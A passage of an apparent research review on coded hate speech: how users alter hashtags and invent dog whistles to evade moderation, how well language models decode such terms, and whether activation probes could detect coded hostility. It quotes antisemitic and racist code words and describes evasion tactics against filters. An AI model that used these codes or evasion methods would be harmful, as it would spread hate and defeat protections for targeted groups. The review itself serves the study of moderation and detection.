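Stewart and colleagues measured each alteration by edit distance, the fewest letters one must insert, delete or substitute to turn the original into the variant. "Anoreksya" is at distance 3 from "anorexia" because "x" changes to "k", "s" is added and "i" changes to "y". Respellings became more common over time, and those at distances 3 and 4 grew the most. A list that blocked only the first round of misspellings would therefore have caught less and less.

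Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), the university's summary of the first study, also reports that posts with altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community. This doesn't establish that the ban made anyone worse, because the people who kept posting after it may already have been the most ill.

### From 4chan to wellness videos

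Some terms survive because they lose their hostile meaning for most of the people who use them. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an organisation that studies extremism, traces slang from extremist forums to larger platforms. It draws on about 305,000 antisemitic posts that ISD collected from more than 15 platforms between September 2025 and March 2026. Only 30–50% of keyword matches were relevant, so a language model sorted them. About a quarter of the posts came from 4chan, but ISD had kept only a fifth of its 4chan material, so Benzoni puts the true share closer to 60%.

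Most terms coined on 4chan don't spread to other sites. 4chan accounted for nearly three-quarters of the use of a group of antisemitic compounds that end in a homophobic slur. Benzoni argues that they didn't spread further because nobody could pass them off as harmless slang. By contrast, "gorillion" circulated on forums at a steady rate for years, then rose sharply on X from October 2023, as the war in Gaza unfolded, while its use on 4chan stayed largely flat.

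The term "goyslop" spread further. It combines "goy", the Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, with "slop", and comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites spread unhealthy food to weaken everyone else. Through 2023 it appeared almost only on forums, but its use surged on larger platforms in late 2025, partly through health and wellness videos. One creator used it in 37 videos in six months. Some users still use it to refer to the conspiracy theory, while others mean only junk food or bad television. The Blue Square Alliance, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, likewise reports that mainstream users often adopted 4chan terms with different meanings.

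Extremists can also adapt general slang. The suffix "-maxxing" began in forums for incels, men who define themselves by their lack of sexual relationships, and became general slang for self-improvement. Extremists then used it to build new terms, such as "jewmaxxing".

Benzoni argues that blocklists can't keep up with this process, and that systems which compare the meaning of texts will also fail because they place a term like "goyslop" close to ordinary talk about food. If this is correct, activation-based controls would have the same problem. But Benzoni didn't test the argument, and it applies better to some posts than to others. A wellness video that uses "goyslop" for crisps may give a model no sign of hostility, and its creator may intend none. A post that says Jews feed people such food to keep them ill states the conspiracy theory in the surrounding words, which gives a model much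 more evidence of hostility.

### Why concealment costs readers

A writer who disguises a message too heavily loses the audience along with the filter. Fillies and colleagues express this trade-off as a choice of the level of alteration, d, that maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

U(d) is the share of readers who understand the message at alteration level d, and D(d) is the probability that a filter detects it. Both fall as d increases.

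Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer can replace one, two or three words in a message. A general audience understands 80%, 50% and 20% of the resulting messages, and the filter catches 90%, 50% and 20%. Multiplying the share understood by the share that gets past the filter gives 0.08, 0.25 and 0.16, so two replacements work best. In a forum where members know the code, they understand 95%, 90% and 85%. With the same filter, the products are 0.095, 0.45 and 0.68, so three replacements work best. Writers can therefore disguise their messages more heavily when readers know the code than when they want to reach strangers.

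In the COVID-19 experiment, Fillies and colleagues tested understanding by asking the models to recover the original words. With about one code word per statement, every model scored below 50%. The models lost the meaning of the code words before they stopped flagging the statements, probably because the remaining words still revealed the message. An unfamiliar code can therefore work against its author by confusing readers before it evades the filter.

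These figures come from language models, which stood in for both human readers and filters. People might grasp the gist of a sentence without being able to name the missing word, and members of a community would already know its codes. The experiment supports the idea of a trade-off, but it can't show when real readers would give up.

Chancellor told the Daily Dot that Instagram users posted the original hashtags alongside the variants to teach readers what the variants meant. This also made it easier for the researchers to collect the variants. A language model trained on such posts could learn the variants in the same way.

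### Does moderation cause the change?

The strongest evidence that bans cause users to alter hashtags comes from a comparison with Twitter, which did not restrict the eating-disorder hashtags. Stewart and colleagues found altered tags in 51.9% of the Instagram posts but only 15.0% of 4,043 tweets. After Instagram's ban, the share of posts with altered tags rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram and did not change significantly on Twitter. Only 23 tweets contained a variant more than one edit away from the original. The Twitter sample was small, though, and the ban kept researchers from searching Instagram for many of the original tags, which may have skewed the Instagram sample towards respellings. Even so, the ban is the most plausible explanation for the sudden rise on Instagram but not Twitter.

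Members in their first ten weeks used the most heavily altered tags, then returned to more standard spellings the longer they stayed. The ban alone doesn't explain this pattern, because long-standing members had just as much reason to avoid moderation. Newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag as their own. Posts with more heavily altered tags also received slightly more likes, which would have encouraged newcomers to use them. Stewart and colleagues suggest that some "newcomers" may have been banned users with new accounts. Moderation would then explain this pattern too, but the data don't show which users had returned.

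Users may also respond to moderation that doesn't exist. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined 200,913 Chinese film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also had accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos had at least one caption in which Latin letters replaced Chinese characters. Words about killing had the highest alteration rate, at only 5.5%. Creators also altered superlatives such as "most" and "first", which Chinese advertising law restricts.

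A vice-president of Douyin has said that the word restrictions apply only to e-commerce and that some of the supposed bans are rumours. Two commercial tools that creators use to check their text flagged only 61 of 171 altered words in a sample. Zhao concludes that creators' beliefs about moderation matter more than the actual rules. This fits Operation Google, which began with an announcement. However, Zhao had no record of what Douyin removes, and the company's denial may be incomplete. The captions also contained little hateful content, so a control that treated every altered word as a sign of hostility would flag thousands of film summaries.

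Slang also changes among people who have nothing to hide. Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026), in *From Utterances to Networks*, tracked slang in 54 Reddit communities using glossaries compiled by their moderators. Terms spread more when the people who used them linked otherwise separate groups, and less when those people were closely tied to their immediate circle. Benzoni similarly describes regular users of both 4chan and X carrying terms from one site to the other. Outside events also matter. A new game mode set off a jump in the use of one Reddit term, much as the war in Gaza preceded the rise of "gorillion".

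Some coded terms would be a poor way to avoid a filter. The ADL reports that "Jew daycare", a phrase that demeans working women and presents feminism as a Jewish invention, gained traction in 2025. The phrase names its target outright, so its users were probably not trying to get past a list of forbidden words.

People respell banned hashtags or swap slurs for company names to avoid moderation, real or expected. Moderation explains much less about which terms catch on and what they come to mean. If a probe screened a chatbot's answers without users' knowledge, users would have little reason to invent new codes, but the language the probe had to recognise would still change.

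## Whether language models know the coded meaning

A probe can't detect a coded meaning that the underlying model has neither learned nor inferred from the text. Researchers have mostly tested for this knowledge by asking models questions and grading the written answers, without examining activations. Their results apply only to the models they tested. A probe reads the activations of one model, so GPT-5's knowledge of a dog whistle doesn't help a probe on a small open model that lacks that knowledge.

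### GPT-3 and the effect of a hint

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 480 forms of the dog whistles in their glossary. In the simplest prompt, they asked GPT-3 what a term meant without hinting at a hidden meaning. Other prompts added the word "secretly", one of five general definitions of a dog whistle, or both. The 12 prompts per form produced 5,760 answers, which Mendelsohn checked by hand. The table shows the share of answers that contained the coded meaning.

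| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 was the same under every prompt, and the definitions explained what a dog whistle is without giving the particular term's meaning. Much of the difference must therefore come from knowledge that GPT-3 had but didn't use under the plain prompt. For 80.3% of the dog whistles, GPT-3 gave the coded meaning under at least one prompt.

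A hint can also lead a model to guess. If told that "inner city" has a secret meaning, it could answer "Black" from the stereotype alone. The researchers didn't test ordinary words with the same prompts, which would have shown how often GPT-3 gives a secret meaning for words that have none.

In a second experiment, researchers asked GPT-3 for examples of dog whistles. Over many prompts, it produced 153 of the 340 in the glossary, including 69.4% of those from formal politics but only 12.9% of those from informal online speech. The only symbol it produced was the triple parentheses. When given terms to explain, it also did worse on the online ones, with 29.4% of its answers correct, compared with 56.0% for formal terms.

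Journalists and scholars have written about phrases like "law and order" for decades, which probably explains much of this difference. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised articles that expose certain phrases as dog whistles. GPT-3 did worst on transphobic terms, many of which are recent or consist of emoji that people put in their profiles instead of their posts.

### Noticing a dog whistle without understanding it

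Readers of real posts aren't told that a dog whistle is present, so they have to notice it before they can decode it. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. Another 25 used a term from the glossary innocently, and the last 25 contained no glossary term. The models received a general definition of dog whistles. Their task was to determine whether each sentence contained one and, if so, to identify and define it. For comparison, 62 crowdworkers did the same task, but chose terms and definitions from lists.

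The researchers scored the answers with F1, a common measure that combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserve the flag) with recall (the share of deserving items that get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 64%. The table gives scores for the crowdworkers, GPT-4 without worked examples in its prompt, and Google's Gemini with worked examples, which scored best overall.

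| | Says whether a dog whistle is present | Picks it out | Defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 64.8% | 33.6% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 85.7% | 48.0% | 37.1% |
| Gemini, with examples | 88.3% | 76.0% | 73.5% |

GPT-4 could often detect a dog whistle in a sentence without being able to identify it. Sometimes the models pointed instead to other language that was provocative but not coded. In a similar case, Mendelsohn and colleagues gave GPT-4 a message containing "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 concluded that the message signalled white supremacy, but it missed the pun and gave a false explanation.

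A probe might similarly flag a post as suspicious, which could be enough to send it to a human reviewer. But if the probe is responding to the provocative words around the dog whistle, it will miss a dog whistle in an otherwise polite post.

Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier by telling the models what each term meant as code. The models had to sort about ten sentences containing the term into coded and ordinary uses. The researchers ran each prompt up to five times and kept only the consistent answers, which raised precision but lowered recall. After this filtering, about 96% of the sentences GPT-4 marked as coded were in fact coded. The test covered only 124 sentences and 13 dog whistles. Because the prompt supplied the meanings, the result is little evidence of whether GPT-4 already knew them. It does show that GPT-4 could match a given meaning to a context, which matters more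 for the second condition, representing the meaning while reading.

The researchers used this method to build the Silent Signals dataset. GPT-4 sorted 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congressional Record, each containing a term from the glossary, and the researchers kept 16,550 as coded. They checked 400 of these by hand and found that 85.3% used the term in the glossary's sense. A few others used it as a dog whistle with a different meaning. "Terrorist", for example, is listed as an Islamophobic term, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. Most of the remaining errors were passages in which the speaker referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it. In one from 2001, Congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned that Muslims feared an American war against Islam.

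Silent Signals is much larger than any earlier collection of dog whistles in context, so it is an obvious source of training data for probes. But its labels are GPT-4's judgments, and a probe trained on them could learn GPT-4's mistakes. Like the glossary, the dataset has no matching set of innocent uses.

Gemini's service blocked answers about sentences with words such as "groomers", and Mixtral, an open model, refused to discuss other sentences. A probe could avoid this problem because it doesn't need a written answer.

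Newer models still differ in how readily they label text as coded. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded language in Chinese online reviews, which mostly expresses complaints, not hate. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1 score. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while the small Qwen2.5 7B had the highest precision.

### Antisemitic posts and indirect hostility

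Many hateful posts contain no term from a glossary. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets from conversations about Jews and Israel. Annotators had labelled 17% of the tweets antisemitic. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.66 when the researchers ran it 30 times on each tweet and took the majority verdict.

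The model's prompt had five steps, and one of the three that helped most was a check for sarcasm, criticism, coded language and quotation. When told only to think step by step, the same model scored 0.57. As with GPT-3, the wording of the prompt affected how much of its ability the model used.

Patel and colleagues also examined 260 tweets that all eight models got wrong. The models often flagged tweets for an offensive word or a stereotype, and they misjudged quotations and news reports. They flagged a tweet in which a typo turned "likes" into an antisemitic slur, and another about the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose first name resembles that slur. A keyword list makes the same kind of mistake. The models had surely learned what the slur meant, but they didn't use the context to rule that meaning out.

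*The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) reports a better result with a newer model. Google's Gemma 4 31B, prompted with the researchers' full labelling instructions, reached an F1 of 83% on German posts but missed about a fifth of the antisemitic ones. This study and the tweet study differ in language, posts and labelling rules, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure progress. Both scores also combine open and coded antisemitism, so a model could score well overall while missing most of the coded posts.

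Giving a model definitions of the categories of antisemitism seems to help most with the kinds that rely on words and symbols. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on classifying reports of antisemitic incidents. Adding short definitions raised GPT-4o's F1 from 56% to 67% on hostile rhetoric and from 61.8% to 74.7% on traditional antisemitic tropes and symbols, the category closest to dog whistles. Definitions didn't help with acts such as vandalism.

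The definitions also made the small Llama model label more harmless reports about Jewish or Israeli events as antisemitic, 13.4% compared with 1.6% without them. GPT-4o made no such errors with or without the definitions. Labelling reports is easier than decoding posts, because a report often states the hostility that a post only implies.

None of these evaluations measures how indirect a post is. *IMPSCORE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a metric for this, defining implicitness as the distance between what a sentence literally says and what the speaker means by it. For example, "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" can implicitly convey the complaint that "You are talking too loudly" states explicitly.

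To score a sentence, a small language model first turns it into a list of numbers. Two learned transformations then extract one shorter list for the literal meaning and another for the intended meaning. A third transformation converts the intended meaning into the same space as the literal one, so that the two are comparable. If s is the literal list and p is the converted list for the intended meaning, the score is

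I = 1 − cos(s, p)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the score runs from 0 (explicit) to 2 (highly implicit). Wang and colleagues trained the metric on 112,580 pairs of implicit and explicit sentences. On pairs not used in training, it scored the implicit sentence higher about 95% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then scored hateful sentences from three datasets for implicitness and sorted them into eight bands. They asked two language models, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, whether each sentence was problematic, and also ran the sentences through OpenAI's moderation service. On ToxiGen and one other dataset, all three systems caught fewer sentences as implicitness rose, and very few in the most implicit bands. On the third dataset, accuracy also fell, but that of the two language models rose again in the most implicit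 band. Wang and colleagues attribute this rise to the similarity of the sentences in that band.

This is good evidence that models miss indirect hostility more often than open hostility. It is weaker evidence about dog whistles, because the metric itself relies on a language model. If that model never learned that "Skype" can mean Jews, it will probably treat a coded sentence as literal. The experiment also doesn't measure how often the systems would flag harmless indirect remarks, because all the test sentences were hateful.

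### Searching for unknown dog whistles

So far the researchers chose the terms or posts and the models judged them. A platform also needs to find codes that nobody has listed yet. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, turned this search into a benchmark called FETCH. A system receives a large collection of posts and about a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the rest. The researchers also built a search system, EarShot, which works in three steps:

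1. A small language model turns every post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. For each post that contains one of the known dog whistles, the system retrieves the nearest other post.
3. The system extracts candidate terms from the retrieved posts. In one version, a language model lists any dog whistles it finds. In the other, a hate speech classifier or a language model first discards posts that look harmless, then keyword software picks out the most prominent words in the rest.

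Sasse and colleagues tested EarShot on three collections. The first was the Reddit part of Silent Signals, where every post should contain a dog whistle. The second was about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The third was 7 million tweets, a million of which contained a listed term. They scored the results with F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because a person has to check every candidate. The table shows the best version of EarShot for each collection.

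| Collection | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 20.3% | 56.3% | 23.3% |
| Gab | 14.8% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| Twitter | 10.0% | 1.5% | 4.6% |

On Twitter, the most realistic setting, the best version of EarShot found fewer than one in fifty of the dog whistles. A less selective version found 60%, but fewer than one in a hundred of its suggestions were correct. EarShot still did better than the older methods in the comparison, most of which look for words that appear in similar contexts.

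The scores could be too low or too high. Answers were checked against the glossary, so a genuine dog whistle that its compilers had missed counted as an error. The language models were also small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters. But their training data may have included the glossary, in which case some of the "unknown" terms weren't new to them.

EarShot had trouble with emoji, usually innocent phrases such as "Federal Reserve", and newer terms such as "jogger". "Jogger" became a racist code word in 2020 after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who had been out jogging. On Gab, the best version of EarShot used a hate speech classifier as its filter and mostly found open slurs, while a simple word-similarity method found subtler terms. The classifier was trained on open hate and had probably discarded the posts that contained the coded terms.

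### Recalling a meaning or working it out

A model can recall a coded meaning from training or infer it from the surrounding text. Most of these tests don't separate the two. GPT-3 could have recalled "cosmopolitan" from an article about antisemitism, and a model that recognises a dog whistle in a sentence may be using both memory and the surrounding words.

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, come closer to separating them. They collected slang from Incels, a misogynist forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one, and had Llama 3.3 70B define 300 terms from each. Experts on the two forums graded the definitions. When the prompt gave only the term and a general definition of in-group language, 44.7% of the definitions of Incels terms were correct. When it included ten posts that used the term, 90.3% were. The longer prompt also named the forum and described its ideology,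 but the researchers found that the posts brought a substantial gain beyond that.

Ten posts helped less with Stormfront, where 73.5% of definitions were correct, not much better than with a single post. De Kock and colleagues think this is because Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols. For example, "KLASP" stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", but Llama expanded it as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", which fits the post about equally well. Context can show that an acronym is a friendly sign-off among Klan supporters, but not what the letters stand for. Many Incels terms are easier because they combine familiar parts, such as "tallcel" for a tall incel.

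Examples can also mislead. "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts in the prompt were about actual helicopters. A control that screens posts one at a time also doesn't have ten examples of each unfamiliar word. With a single post, Llama did only slightly better on Incels terms than with none, so the 90.3% figure is too optimistic for that setting.

The clearest test of inference is *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers took 80 tweets that used slang terms for opioids, such as "smack", and 80 that used the same words in other senses. They replaced each slang term with the name of a Pokémon so that the models couldn't recall its drug meaning.

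With the original words, the models classified 90–100% of the tweets correctly. After those words were replaced with unfamiliar slang, average precision was 98.1%, but average recall fell to 58.7%. A typical model identified about 47 of the 80 opioid tweets and wrongly flagged about one of the others.

Pokémon names already have an innocent meaning, so the test resembles the use of "Skype" for a slur more than the invention of a word like "gorillion". It gives some reason to expect that models can work out what a new substitution of this kind means. But the models only had to classify whether a tweet was about opioids, and they could sometimes do so from its other words, perhaps a mention of a dose or withdrawal, without interpreting the Pokémon name. A post with a dog whistle may contain no comparable clue, especially if its author wants to be able to deny the hostile meaning.

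Recalling what a term means helped the models elsewhere in the study. The human annotator had marked a tweet mentioning "actavis" as unrelated to opioids, but all four models flagged it. The company Actavis used to make a cough syrup containing codeine, and the researchers concluded that the models were probably right.

A model can't have learned a term coined after its training, so it has to infer the meaning from context unless someone supplies it. This should be easiest when the term combines familiar parts, or when it replaces a word in a sentence whose subject is otherwise clear. It should be hardest for acronyms and arbitrary names in sentences that give few clues. Old words with new hostile senses, such as "Skype", are also difficult.

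Most of the figures in these studies come from models that developers have since replaced, so they probably understate how many established dog whistles the best models of late 2026 can recall. Better recall doesn't help with a code that is newer than the training data. Developers also often filter out toxic text before training, which may remove some of the vocabulary a model needs. De Kock and colleagues instead further trained a smaller model on posts from the two forums. This raised its scores for detecting radical content by up to about five points, even though much of the test material came from other extremist movements.

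It is unclear how much models learn a code's meaning from people who use it and how much from people who explain it. Mendelsohn and colleagues proposed an experiment that would control whether the training data openly identifies a term as a dog whistle. If models need such explanations, they will tend to learn a new code only after outsiders have discovered it, and by then its users may have moved on to another.

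## Whether the coded sense appears in the activations

A model that can define a dog whistle when asked may still process the word literally when it appears in a post, in which case a probe would have no hostile meaning to detect. No published study appears to have located a dog whistle's coded sense in a language model's activations. The closest evidence comes from other expressions with two meanings, especially the words "black" and "white", which can refer to colours or to races.

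### "Black" as a colour or a race

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Meta's open model Llama 3, which was trained only to predict text, with the aligned version, which was trained further to be helpful and safe. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with guilt, weapons and negative traits.

Explicit prompts were questions about how far the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts were instructions to pair up the same words, with no question about the model's opinion. An unbiased model would score near 0% on the explicit prompts, because it would reject the statements, and near 50% on the implicit prompts, because it would pair "black" with the negative item about half the time. The table shows the scores of the 70-billion-parameter version, Llama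 3 70B.

| | Explicit bias | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| Aligned | 8.13% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much worse. When the implicit prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model's bias score fell to 38.5%. When the prompts labelled the two words as colours, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as without the label. The aligned model therefore behaved as if "black" meant a colour unless something in the prompt pointed to race.

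To check this, Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. In activation patching, researchers save a model's activations at a chosen token and layer in one text, use them to replace the activations at a token in a second text, and see how the output changes. Sun and colleagues saved the activations of "black" or "white" from the implicit prompts. They then substituted these for the activations of a placeholder in a text that asked what the placeholder referred to, "race or color". If the saved activations carried the racial sense, the answer "race" should have become more likely.

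They summarised the result as a race-blind score, averaged over all layers:

score = change in P(colour) − change in P(race)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that patching raises the probability of "colour" from 40% to 55% and lowers that of "race" from 50% to 45%. The score is 0.15 − (−0.05) = 0.20. A positive score means that the activations favour the colour reading, and a negative score the race reading.

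| Source of the activations | Aligned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in implicit prompts | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same words, labelled as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names associated with a race | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the base model, the activations were almost evenly balanced between the racial and colour readings. In the aligned model, the activations for an unlabelled "black" looked just like those for a "black" labelled as a colour. The aligned model could still represent race, as the result for names shows, but it didn't do so for the ambiguous words. Sun and colleagues also had the models describe their own activations, and the aligned model gave 74.4% fewer descriptions that mentioned race than the base model did.

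### Putting race back in

Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model avoided a stereotype only when it represented the subject as race. If so, adding the racial sense should reduce the bias. They saved the activations of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and replaced the original activations in the implicit prompts with them. In the aligned 8B model, average implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

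The researchers made the replacement in ten consecutive layers at a time, and it worked best in early layers. In layers 5–14, it lowered the link between "black" and negative words from 100% to 75%, guilt from 100% to 82.5%, and weapons from 90% to 70%. Replacements starting after layer 18 of 32 had little or no effect, probably because the interpretation of the words was already fixed by then.

Further training worked better than patching. Sun and colleagues trained the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous "black" or "white" received an answer about race, and implicit bias fell to 42.4%. Training only the first 20 layers worked equally well, while training only the last 12 left implicit bias at 58.7%. Explicit bias fell too, so making the model more aware of race didn't make it more willing to endorse stereotypes. But when the training covered all layers or only the last 12, the model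 failed to give a definite answer about 17% of the time, up from 0.7%.

The explanation is less certain than the main result. The large gap between explicit and implicit bias comes from the 70B model, while the patching and interventions used the 8B model. The aligned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, so representing race wasn't enough to prevent biased answers. Some of the implicit bias may also concern the colour itself, since English has phrases such as "black mark" and "blacklist". Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for harm, but it doesn't show that the model was drawing on a racial stereotype.

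For dog whistles, the experiment shows that the second condition can fail on its own. Llama 3 had certainly learned that "black" can refer to a race, but its activations favoured the non-racial meaning when the prompt allowed either. The experiment also suggests that alignment could make a model less suitable for probing. A model that has learned to avoid the subject of race may be less likely to interpret "inner city" racially, and developers usually attach probes to aligned models.

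The task was word association, though, and the prompts didn't include anyone speaking to an in-group. Dictionaries list the racial sense of "black", but few readers know the coded sense of "Skype". A list of word pairs also lacks the evidence about a speaker's persona that a real post might contain. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how often models miss the coded sense of a dog whistle, or whether inserting that sense would help a probe detect it.

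### Which layer and which token

A slur is easier to find in the activations than a dog whistle. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that a slur remains offensive inside a conditional sentence or a report of someone else's words. Its offensiveness may well be stored in the lookup table, whereas the hostile sense of "cosmopolitan" depends on context and can only appear in later layers. A probe on the earliest layers could therefore do well on slurs and still miss every dog whistle that has an innocent meaning.

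Idioms suggest how quickly a second meaning can appear. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) traced "That was a piece of cake" through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. By layer 4, the activations at the last word resembled those for "That was easy", with a cosine similarity of about 0.6. For near-copies such as "That was a slice of cake", which have no figurative meaning, the similarity stayed below about 0.45. Most of the processing happened at the last word of the idiom, which is probably also the best place for a probe to read a phrase such as "every damn time".

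Gomes also found no universal "idiom direction" in the model. The components that link an idiom's words to one another used a different direction for each idiom. If dog whistles work similarly, researchers probably won't find a single direction for coded language, so a probe would have to detect the hostility the codes convey.

A model can also represent both meanings at once. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 1B on sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where a next word like "sick" fits the figurative meaning and one like "angry" fits the literal one. Across 245 idioms, disabling parts of the first few layers at the idiom's words made figurative endings less likely and literal endings more likely. Doing the same after layer 4 had little effect.

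At the next word, "because", the activations favoured the figurative meaning from the middle layers on. The idiom's own words passed mainly literal information directly to the end of the sentence. When an earlier sentence pointed to the literal meaning, the model started suppressing the figurative one in its earliest layers and kept adjusting its interpretation in the middle layers.

A probe could therefore get different results from a coded phrase and from the word after it. It is hard to predict from idioms which of the two would carry more of the coded sense, because the model may default to the more common meaning. For "kick the bucket", that is the figurative meaning, "die". For a dog whistle it is usually the innocent one, as with "cosmopolitan", which most people use to mean "worldly".

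Timing can also matter. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) studied errors such as answering "yes" when asked whether a man who went fishing and walked over to the bank can use an ATM there. They gave Gemma 2 9B a clue ("I am holding a fishing rod"), an ambiguous word ("I see a bank") and a question about the word's meaning. Adding up to five unrelated sentences sharply reduced accuracy.

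The model carried information from "bank" to the question's words mostly in the middle layers, and its final answer became readable about halfway through the network. Hiding the clue from the other words lowered accuracy only when done in the first half of the layers. When unrelated sentences were added, the right meaning appeared in the activations at "bank" in later layers. If it appeared only in the late layers, the model had already used the unresolved version to process the question. To test this, the researchers copied the activations at "bank" from later layers into earlier ones, and accuracy improved.

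A long thread could delay the coded sense of a dog whistle in the same way. The model might then answer questions as if the word were innocent, even though a probe on late layers at the word itself could detect the coded sense. A probe that reads only the end of the post would miss it, because the coded sense would not have reached that position. Lepori and colleagues built their prompts to provoke errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary text.

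### Recognising harm and refusing

Engineers could also try to detect coded hate by checking the activations for signs that the model is about to refuse. This works only if the model refuses whenever it recognises harm, and several studies suggest that it doesn't always do so.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the markers that follow it, just before the model answers. The comparison used two reference groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model mistakenly accepted lay closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it mistakenly refused lay closer to the harmless group. At the end of the markers, the mistakenly accepted requests lay closer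 to the accepted group, and the mistakenly refused ones lay closer to the refused group. The first position therefore reflected harmfulness, and the second reflected what the model was about to do.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1, so they were nearly unrelated. Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. To separate the two effects, they took a request about making a cake and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No".

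The "Certainly" answer is stronger evidence than the unchanged "No". A push towards refusing should make "No" more likely whatever the model's judgement, so an unchanged "No" doesn't show that the judgement stayed the same. In a LessWrong discussion of the work, the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may simply produce words of refusal. But a push towards refusing can't explain "Certainly", so the harmfulness direction must represent something else. *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

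The LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* also reports that harmfulness directions can differ between kinds of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. A harmfulness direction derived from requests about weapons may therefore detect hate poorly, whether the hate is coded or open.

In each layer of a model, attention first brings information from other tokens into a token's activations, and then a component called an MLP transforms the result for each token separately. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model gets from recognising harm to refusing, comparing 18 aligned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their base versions. Probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, most easily from attention in the early layers, and alignment did not systematically improve this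 separation.

Alignment mainly strengthened the push towards refusal. The MLPs' contribution to refusing harmful prompts grew in all 18 pairs, and the median share of that contribution from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. In six models that reason before answering, harmfulness remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal appeared only as the answer began.

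These results are consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that alignment weakened the racial reading of ambiguous words. Weng and colleagues measured how well probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones overall, and probes could still do this well even if the model had lost the second meaning of some words. Together, the two studies suggest that alignment does little to help a model represent coded hate and may sometimes hinder it.

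Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested which information a model uses when it refuses. The experiment used OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and 42 matched pairs of requests, each with one morally acceptable request and one unacceptable one. Reblitz-Richardson found a set of directions related to morality and patched a growing number of them from one request into the other. The table shows how much of a full patch's effect each partial patch reproduced.

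| Moral directions patched | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The effect on the model's moral judgement kept growing as more moral directions were included, while the effect on refusal levelled off after three. A single direction for harm affected refusal about as much (0.33) as all 16 moral directions. If OLMo-3 processes dog whistles in the same way, a coded insult could affect its moral judgement without making it refuse. A control built on the refusal direction would then miss the insult, while one built on a broader moral representation might catch it.

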